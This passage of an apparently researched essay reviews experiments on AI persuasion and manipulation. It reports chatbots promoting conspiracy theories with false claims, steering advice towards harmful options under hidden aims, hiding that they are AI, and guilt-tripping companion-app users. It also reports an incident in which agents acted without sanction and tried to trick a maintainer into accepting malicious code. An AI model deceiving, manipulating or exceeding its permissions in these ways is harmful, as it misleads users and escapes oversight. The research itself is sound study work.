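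The experiments by Matz and colleagues differ from those in *Levers* in design as well as size. They tested messages about subjects such as exercise and charitable donations, and matched them to people's preferences. *Levers* tested conversations about politics, in which even a chatbot with no personal details about a participant could answer her objections. Personal details may add little to what a chatbot learns by talking to someone, but more to a message that can't be adjusted to the person's response.

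The small average effect of personalisation in *Levers* also doesn't show that personalisation is harmless. The models used ordinary facts to argue about policies. A message aimed at a customer's fear of illness might strongly affect a few anxious people while leaving the average almost unchanged.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of the claims the models made in *Levers* were accurate. A language model with web access checked 466,769 of them and rated 81% as more accurate than not. On a sample of claims, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

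Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose:

| Change | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) told to use facts | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 told to use facts, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 told to use facts, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The "before" column combines the other instructions. The share of claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the less persuasive August version. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points. In the combinations that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

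The evidence doesn't support the idea that the models persuaded people by making things up. Llama 3.1 405B became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to use fabricated information, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

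The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, offers another explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*, which is that a model may run out of reliable facts as it makes more claims and turn to weaker material. The falsehoods would then be a side effect of making more claims. Persuasion doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. Fine-tuning on successful dialogues made the open models 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

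In the expert study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive effect, and participants seemed almost unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely linked as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

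Hackenburg and colleagues didn't randomly replace true claims with false ones, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied accuracy directly. It's still a serious problem if listeners can't notice false claims as they hear them. Whether the claims are true then depends mainly on the companies and campaigns that run the chatbot. Some models in the expert study were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the choice of model affects how many false claims people hear.

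### From attitudes to action

Information may matter much less when the goal is to get people to do something. The petition study involved 14,779 British adults, whose conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. The chatbots had instructions to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim. Signing rose by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Both figures include the effect of simply being urged to sign.

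In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the kind of information-based instructions that had worked best in *Levers*. These chatbots changed support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots with other persuasive instructions. But they raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. Conditions where people reported learning more had larger effects on attitudes (correlation 0.87), but not on signing (correlation −0.15, not significant).

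The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from small agreements to a pledge raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could use any of the strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points.

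This fits the finding that the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who may need a reason to sign now more than they need facts. But the strategies differed only modestly, with the worst producing about two-thirds as many extra signatures as the best, so getting people into the conversation may matter more than the technique.

In the first experiment, people also gave an average of 8 pence more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep their donation with that organisation when offered the chance to switch to another charity. Like signing, these actions take little effort or money, and the results might not extend to getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

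Claim density may therefore not explain why AI raised more money than the professional canvassers in the expert study. The AI had instructions to give facts, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The largest difference was in helping people form a concrete plan to give. However, people who felt convinced may have rated everything about their partner more highly. The donation experiment didn't include the constrained AI, so it is unknown whether slowing AI down would remove its lead in fundraising as it did in argument.

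## Experiments on deception and other manipulative tactics

AI's lead over debaters and canvassers doesn't by itself show that it is better at manipulating people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that people easily confuse persuasion with manipulation. The skills overlap, but besides building an argument as a barrister does, a confidence trickster has to lie convincingly, hide what he wants, find his victim's weak points and win her trust. A fair test would give AI and people the same manipulative task, but most experiments so far have tested only the AI.

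The quiz experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, because Claude and paid human persuaders both had to argue for wrong answers. Claude lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with people who answered alone, and the human persuaders lowered it by 8. Claude was clearly better at misleading people, but the human persuaders were ordinary survey workers, and the questions covered subjects such as trivia and optical illusions.

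*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compared how well people and a language model could reword written statements to fool a classifier, a program trained to separate truthful statements from deceptive ones. The model was better and more efficient than people at making lies look truthful. People could also make true statements look like lies, which the model failed to do, perhaps because developers train models to be honest and helpful. Liars mostly need the skill the model was better at. But people detect deception barely better than chance, so a lie that can fool a program may be little better than an ordinary lie at fooling a person.

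In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen (2025) goes further and concludes that AI systems are better than humans at deception. The classifier result suggests that this depends on the kind of deception.

### Whether a flood of claims is manipulation

The persuasion experiments would also be evidence about manipulation if AI persuaded people in a manipulative way. AI's advantage seems to come largely from the number of claims it makes. In the expert study, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about one every 23 seconds in a typical fourteen-minute conversation.

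The argument for calling this manipulation is that people can't check the reasons they are given when 37 claims arrive in fourteen minutes. Checking a sample can miss the false ones. Suppose 11 of the 37 are false, close to the 30% rate in the most persuasive combinations in *Levers*. Someone who looks up three at random will find nothing wrong about a third of the time, and may then trust the rest.

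But if giving people more claims than they can verify counts as manipulation, so does a lot of honest teaching. Audiences can't verify most of what is in a lecture, a textbook or a surgeon's account of an operation. Even a coached debater's four or five claims are hard to verify during a chat. The models also had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, not to wear anyone down.

Whether the persuader takes care to be right seems to matter more than the number of claims. A surgeon who knew that three in ten of her statements were wrong, and kept making them because they convinced patients, would be manipulating her patients even if she didn't know which statements were false. If all 37 claims are accurate and relevant, the listener has learned a lot quickly, and her only complaint would be about what the chatbot left out. An experiment could help separate these cases by giving some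 participants an hour with a search engine before their final rating. If the effect lasted through that hour, it would look much more like rational persuasion than if it disappeared.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Most conspiracy theories are false, so anyone arguing for them has few facts to use. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants were randomly assigned to an AI that argued either for or against the theory, and they rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o.

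| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when AI argued for the theory | Change when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with instructions to use accurate arguments (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

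Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at talking people into a conspiracy theory as out of one. OpenAI's standard safeguards rarely stopped the model, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused.

With the accuracy instruction in the third experiment, GPT-4o's effect when arguing for a theory was roughly 60% smaller, though it made nearly as many substantive claims per conversation (about 12.0, compared with 12.6). The number of claims alone can't explain that drop. In *Levers*, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect, but those conversations were about policies, where both sides usually have true facts to cite. False claims may matter much more when the position being argued is false. The comparison with and without the instruction is imperfect, because the researchers recruited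 each experiment's participants separately and the instruction may have made the AI more cautious in other ways. The remaining 4.6-point effect suggests that a chatbot can mislead people with few outright falsehoods.

People didn't seem to resent being misled, probably because they didn't notice. In the first experiment, those who heard the AI argue for the conspiracy rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those who heard it argue against the conspiracy did. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. Both groups rated the AI as about equally unbiased.

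Other results are more reassuring. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Arguing against a theory also had a large positive effect on the mock social-media posts participants wrote, whereas arguing for one had little effect. Corrections also worked. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49 to 99 after they talked to GPT-4o, then to 10 after a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. On average, the correction in the first experiment left people almost 6 points less convinced than they were at the start. But participants received the correction immediately, and a real manipulator would not provide one.

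These experiments show that AI can spread false beliefs, but they included no human persuaders, so they don't show that AI does this better than a person skilled at promoting conspiracy theories.

### Advice with a hidden aim

A manipulator can also pose as a neutral adviser. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each, either financial (what to buy) or emotional (such as how to handle a conflict). Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. The harmful emotional responses were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

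Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first agent tried to help. The second secretly aimed to steer participants to a harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
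| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for the first two agents, 35.8% and 62.3%, but the conclusion is the same. Giving an agent a hidden aim did a lot of harm, and adding tactics did not detectably increase it. But each group had only about 38 people making three financial decisions apiece, so the comparison between the two manipulative agents has a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points. The tactics could have made the agent substantially more or less effective.

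The tactics may also have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial decisions, 13% of participants whose agent had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose agent also used tactics. Even so, 79% of the second group found the agent helpful.

The experiment had no group that made the decisions without AI, so part of the gap between helpful and manipulative agents reflects the benefit of good advice. It also had no human adviser with a hidden aim, such as a salesperson on commission, which would have been a natural comparison.

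### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Google DeepMind researchers made a similar comparison with far more people, running nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). They measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or took an action afterwards (efficacy).

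Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. About a third talked to a Gemini model that had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a Gemini model that had a covert goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, everyone could act, for example by signing a petition, or by giving up part of a bonus for a campaign group or a trial of the supplement.

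In the policy experiments, another language model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

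The instruction to manipulate helped in some other cases. In the finance experiments, it led more people to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but it didn't reverse more views or get more people to stake money. In the health experiments, it reversed more preferences than either the goal alone or the cards. The health results are hard to interpret because Gemini with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive on health, possibly because of its safety training. The cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually persuasive.

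Some tactics may even backfire. People were less likely to move in the direction Gemini was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't adjust them for the number of tests they ran. Gemini may also have appealed to fear and guilt because someone was already resisting.

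Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effects on people. The count is also an imperfect measure of manipulation, since some of the fears Gemini appealed to may have been justified by the facts. But if manipulation is harmful partly because of the process, a model that often attempts it still does harm even if it rarely succeeds. A company also can't assume that results from one topic in one country hold for others. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

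Models can use such tactics without being asked to persuade anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes cyber-security tests in 2026, with some safety filters disabled, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a model in one such incident tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, a tactic known as social engineering.

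### Inference, concealment and attachment

That review, from December 2026, draws on two years of research with more than 80,000 participants. Some of AISI's studies measured abilities useful for manipulation, without asking the AI to manipulate anyone.

A manipulator benefits from knowing things that the victim hasn't revealed, and AISI found that models can infer hidden facts. An insurer's chatbot could use this ability to find out which customers worry about illness. But finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that a chatbot can exploit it. *Levers* found that personal information added less than half a point to persuasion.

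An AI that manipulates people may also need to hide that it is an AI. AISI's *RealityTest* (2026) examines whether chatbots admit to being AI. Researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries the last message of a conversation and asked what they would write or say next to find out whether they were dealing with a machine. Only 31% of the participants' questions were direct. Others were about the speaker's life, for instance, or suggested a video call. People were least direct in the scenarios involving deception. In dating scenarios, they may have worried about offending a real person.

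The researchers then put the direct questions to models playing roles such as a bank's customer-service agent. Depending on the model, the 17 text models admitted to being AI in 8% to 92% of their answers, and the six speech models in 10% to 57%. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model. When the researchers told the three best models of each kind "Never say you are AI", disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from nearly 90% with no role or instructions to below 5%.

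Anyone who deploys a chatbot can therefore easily get it to conceal that it is an AI. *RealityTest* counted evasive answers as failures to disclose, so the low disclosure rates don't mean the models usually claimed to be human. They also don't show how many people an evasive answer would fool.

A manipulator has more power over someone who is attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers altered these lists to control how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. They trained a steering vector, v, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience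 and interest in the user. During conversations, they multiplied v by a number, λ, and added the result to the model's own lists. Setting λ to 1 made the chatbot very warm, −1 made it cold and formal, and 0 left it unchanged.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) produced the most attachment, and too much warmth put people off. The typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of about λ = 0.28.

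About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependence. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and about 9 points more common when the conversations were also about emotional subjects instead of politics. The month of relationship-seeking conversation had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

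People can grow attached to a chatbot because it is pleasant company, without being manipulated. But their attachment makes it easier for the chatbot to make them feel guilty about leaving, or to sell them something. The experiment didn't test whether a chatbot could exploit attachment in this way, or compare the chatbot with a human companion. Since these studies measured inference, concealment and attachment separately, they can't show what one system could do with all three.

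### What ethics rules keep out of the laboratory

Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics. They therefore invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and told participants so afterwards. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions and excluded people whose physical or mental health might put them at risk. Costello and colleagues corrected the AI's false claims at the end of the session. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout the month.

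These precautions are sensible, but they prevent researchers from testing whether a chatbot could persuade someone to hand over their savings or stop taking their medication. Researchers also can't leave a harmful false belief in place for a year to see how long it lasts. They can hire champion debaters, but they can hardly hire practising fraudsters to manipulate volunteers. The comparison therefore leaves out the most skilled human manipulators, which makes AI look better at manipulation, relative to humans, than it otherwise might.

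Other precautions probably exaggerate the effect on an average adult. People take less care over an imaginary purchase than a real one, and may trust an adviser more when it is part of a study. Real customers can also search for a second opinion, but Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they wouldn't discover the campaign groups were fictitious.

But experiments probably understate the effect on the people most at risk. Suppose 2% of a population is vulnerable to a tactic, which leads half of them to make a ruinous decision and affects nobody else. An experiment on the whole population would show an increase of one percentage point in ruinous decisions, which most studies are too small to detect. An experiment that screened out the vulnerable people would show no effect.

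## What is observed outside the laboratory

A University of Zurich experiment that became public in 2025 tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike volunteers, didn't know they were taking part in research. They also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. The researchers ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites experts' warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

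People who post on the forum can award a "delta" to any comment that changed or significantly challenged their view. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. According to Linch, this put them at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. He contrasts this result with an OpenAI test in which paid raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile.

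This is impressive, but it is a narrow kind of persuasion. People go to the forum to hear the other side, and a delta doesn't show how far an opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The deltas don't show how much of the success came from the arguments and how much from the invented experience.

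The ethical objections are serious. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part and couldn't refuse, and a rape survivor might have confided in an account that was only pretending to be one. Linch agrees that the study was unethical, but he thinks this makes it more realistic, because people who misuse AI will ignore research ethics too. He has a point about the persuader, but the audience was still unrepresentative, because most people whom a propagandist wants to reach haven't asked anyone to change their minds, as the forum's users had.

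### Voters before real elections

Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during real campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue, describes the experiments. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

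The conversations moved support for a candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who initially opposed the candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. Effects reached double digits on the psychedelics measure, about which voters presumably had weaker views.

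The *New York Times* reporters Myers and Rosenbluth, in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, put a chatbot conversation at roughly four times the persuasive power of a television advert. This comparison needs care because moving someone on a preference scale doesn't necessarily change their vote. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 on a preference scale will still vote for Trump.

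These experiments also used volunteers, who knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia. Although the elections were real, the researchers arranged the conversations.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and paid registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group kept the normal chatbot. Another got a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The last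 group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

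The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with an interval from about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues had tried to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument, so they added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

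The effect is small partly because not everyone in the covert group received an argument, and partly because a passing remark in a conversation about something else is weaker than several minutes of argument. People in the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to receive at least one argument for the assigned side. Dividing the effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.068 for the people who received an argument because of the secret instructions, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

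Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert argument might have appeared weeks before the final survey. If the open effect faded as GPT-4o's did in *Levers*, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is four times the covert effect instead of ten. In line with this, the covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, although these people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about.

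Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But their trust in it didn't measurably fall, and they didn't send measurably fewer messages during the eight weeks.

### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot first has to get people to talk to one. According to a much-repeated figure, only 73 people in 8,000 were willing to talk politics with an AI. The figure appears, attributed to researchers at Yale, in Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature that *Science* ran in August 2026.

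The figure of 73 in 8,000 comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the study in which older Claude models had only matched campaign videos. The researchers ran an advert on Meta, the owner of Facebook, offering people $1 to have a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 sent at least two. This was the response to one online advert by a university, and people scroll past most adverts. The other 8,180 might still have discussed politics with an AI if they had already been using one.

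Tadepalli cites a campaign with a response rate of 1.7%, which is a reasonable guide to what a campaign can expect from strangers. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text undecided voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a firm reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%. The same firm says that 5–10% of people respond, so it may send several texts to each person.

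The effect on everyone a campaign contacts is the effect of a conversation, multiplied by the share of people who take part, multiplied by the share of the effect that lasts. Here are two versions with measured numbers:

| | Effect of a conversation | Share who take part | Share that lasts | Effect across everyone contacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants, with the $1 advert | 13 points | 0.88% | 38% after five weeks | 0.044 points |
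| Preference for a presidential candidate, with Wisconsin's reply rate | 2.5 points | 0.9% | 33% after a month | 0.008 points |

The top row represents about four extra supporters for every 10,000 people who see the advert. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that rate to 130 million American adults and get 57,000 votes. At the price they paid, reaching all 130 million would cost only about $4 million. But the estimate assumes that each new supporter is a vote gained, that the response rate holds at that scale, and that people who click on an advert are as persuadable as paid survey participants. The researchers' transcripts cast doubt on the last assumption.

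Chen and colleagues also estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote, against $100 for YouTube adverts, but their assumptions favour the chatbots. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in an experiment would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%, while applying no discount to the chatbot. The median answer was 14%, which would bring the cost of the YouTube adverts down to about $7 per vote. Simon repeats nearly the same range for chatbots as evidence that AI persuasion is cheap.

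In Chen and colleagues' later experiment, newer chatbots moved support for the same tuition policy by about 20 points. If the same share of that effect lasted, the cost per vote would fall by roughly a third but would remain well above $7.

### Companion apps and scams

Companion apps already have an audience, because their users come to talk. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. The chatbot answered roughly four in ten with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased participants' activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

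The baseline for that multiple is presumably very low, since people who have said goodbye have little reason to keep typing. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence of manipulation by products already on sale, and the guilt trips fit the pressure account. The audit had no human comparison, and a good one is hard to think of because few friends have a commercial reason to prolong a conversation.

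In fraud, AI's main advantage may be cost, because a fraudster who can get an expert's results without paying an expert doesn't need AI to outperform one. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent 101 participants emails designed to make them click a link. AI that researched its targets and wrote to them without human help got 54% to click, the same as human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. The participants were split into four groups, so the study was too small to rule out a substantial difference between the AI and the experts in either direction.

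It is much harder to find out how much money real victims lose to AI scams. Police reports are a poor guide because victims usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote to them.

### Campaigns and influence operations

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the adverts came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Tadepalli points out that Republicans then did badly, and that polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. He argues that if AI had been winning voters over, the party that used it most should have beaten its polls.

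This is weak evidence. Polls miss for many reasons, and an effect of a few hundredths of a point would be impossible to detect within an error of four points. AI-generated adverts may be cheaper to make, but viewers can't argue with them, and AI's lead over people in experiments comes from conversations.

The same problem affects Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT and came from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. None of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

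These operations mostly failed to find an audience, so they provide little evidence of what would have happened if they had. They also relied heavily on short posts, and in the experiments with single messages, AI had no clear advantage over human writers. The first OpenAI report, from 2024, also predates the models that beat expert debaters.

### Why superhuman persuasion might be hard to see

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, somebody should be succeeding with it. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to experiments, so he thinks AI's persuasive ability, broadly understood, is between a median human's and a median professional's. Simon accepts that chatbots persuade people who talk to them, but thinks that getting anyone's attention is the difficult part.

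Limited attention is the best-supported constraint on AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Around 1% of people reply to a campaign's chatbot, and people already using a chatbot rarely discuss elections with it. Velez and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

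Another obstacle is that people may read a message without wanting a conversation. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, calls getting people to engage a high bar. Tadepalli reports that only 10–20% of those who answered one campaign's chatbot stayed in touch with it for an hour or more. People who do are probably already interested in politics, which may make them harder to persuade.

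Mistrust could also matter. A voter in Ohio told NPR that she had no idea who was behind the texts she received. But the experiments give little reason to think that knowing they are talking to an AI is enough to protect people. Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that called itself human and one that said it was an AI. In the eight-week experiment, people could easily tell that the open conversation was trying to persuade them, and it still did. Mistrust may do more to stop people from replying than to stop them from being persuaded once they do.

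Finally, as Vargiu and Nai note, voters hear many competing messages. In an experiment, participants usually hear only one side, whereas in a real campaign the other side replies. This limits human persuaders as well as AI. If adverts and canvassers also move very few votes, a chatbot could be twice as persuasive as the best of them and still have no visible effect on an election. The lack of observed effects is therefore strong evidence against predictions that AI will swing elections at will, but only weak evidence against the finding that it is more persuasive than people in conversation.

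### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that covert influence would go unnoticed. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a report that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI. Firms that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients prefer not to talk about it. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines a chatbot answering a question about dinner by mentioning that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

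Hiding who is trying to persuade doesn't by itself make the persuasion effective. The eight-week experiment tested something close to Teeny's example and found a very small effect. The paper on it adds that outsiders could catch a company by regularly putting the same questions to its chatbot. When xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations in May 2025, people noticed quickly, but a subtler bias would take longer to find.

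A better reply is that chatbots already have an audience. *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (Higher Ground Labs, 2026) describes polling in which 15% of voters said they planned to use one to learn about candidates. If 15% of voters had a persuasive conversation, instead of 0.9%, the table's result for candidate preference would rise from 0.008 to about 0.13 points. For a policy like the tuition fees, the result would be 0.75 points, enough to decide a close vote.

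Those voters would be asking an ordinary assistant, however, not one instructed to persuade them. The risk then comes mainly from the few companies that run popular chatbots, or from anyone who can influence their answers, and much less from campaigns. The size of the audience is also uncertain. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites an estimate of 650,000 political questions to chatbots per week, from a study commissioned by a firm aligned with the Democrats. That is about one for every 400 American adults. In Anthropic's data, though, politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of American conversations with Claude.

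People who think the risk is real also say that small effects can add up through repetition. So far, the evidence is against this for brief remarks. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the covert effect grew from week to week. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. Nobody has tested eight weeks of long, open arguments. Few people would sit through them unless they enjoyed the company, as users of companion apps might.

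The last reply is that adoption takes time. Convos, the firm behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about half of its target of 100 by July 2026. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026), a Republican operative described AI agents that phone voters as still to come. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment had only written instructions, not the training that made models more persuasive in *Levers*. This reply is reasonable for now, but it gets weaker with every election in which many campaigns use good chatbots with no visible effect.

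### Evidence that would settle the dispute

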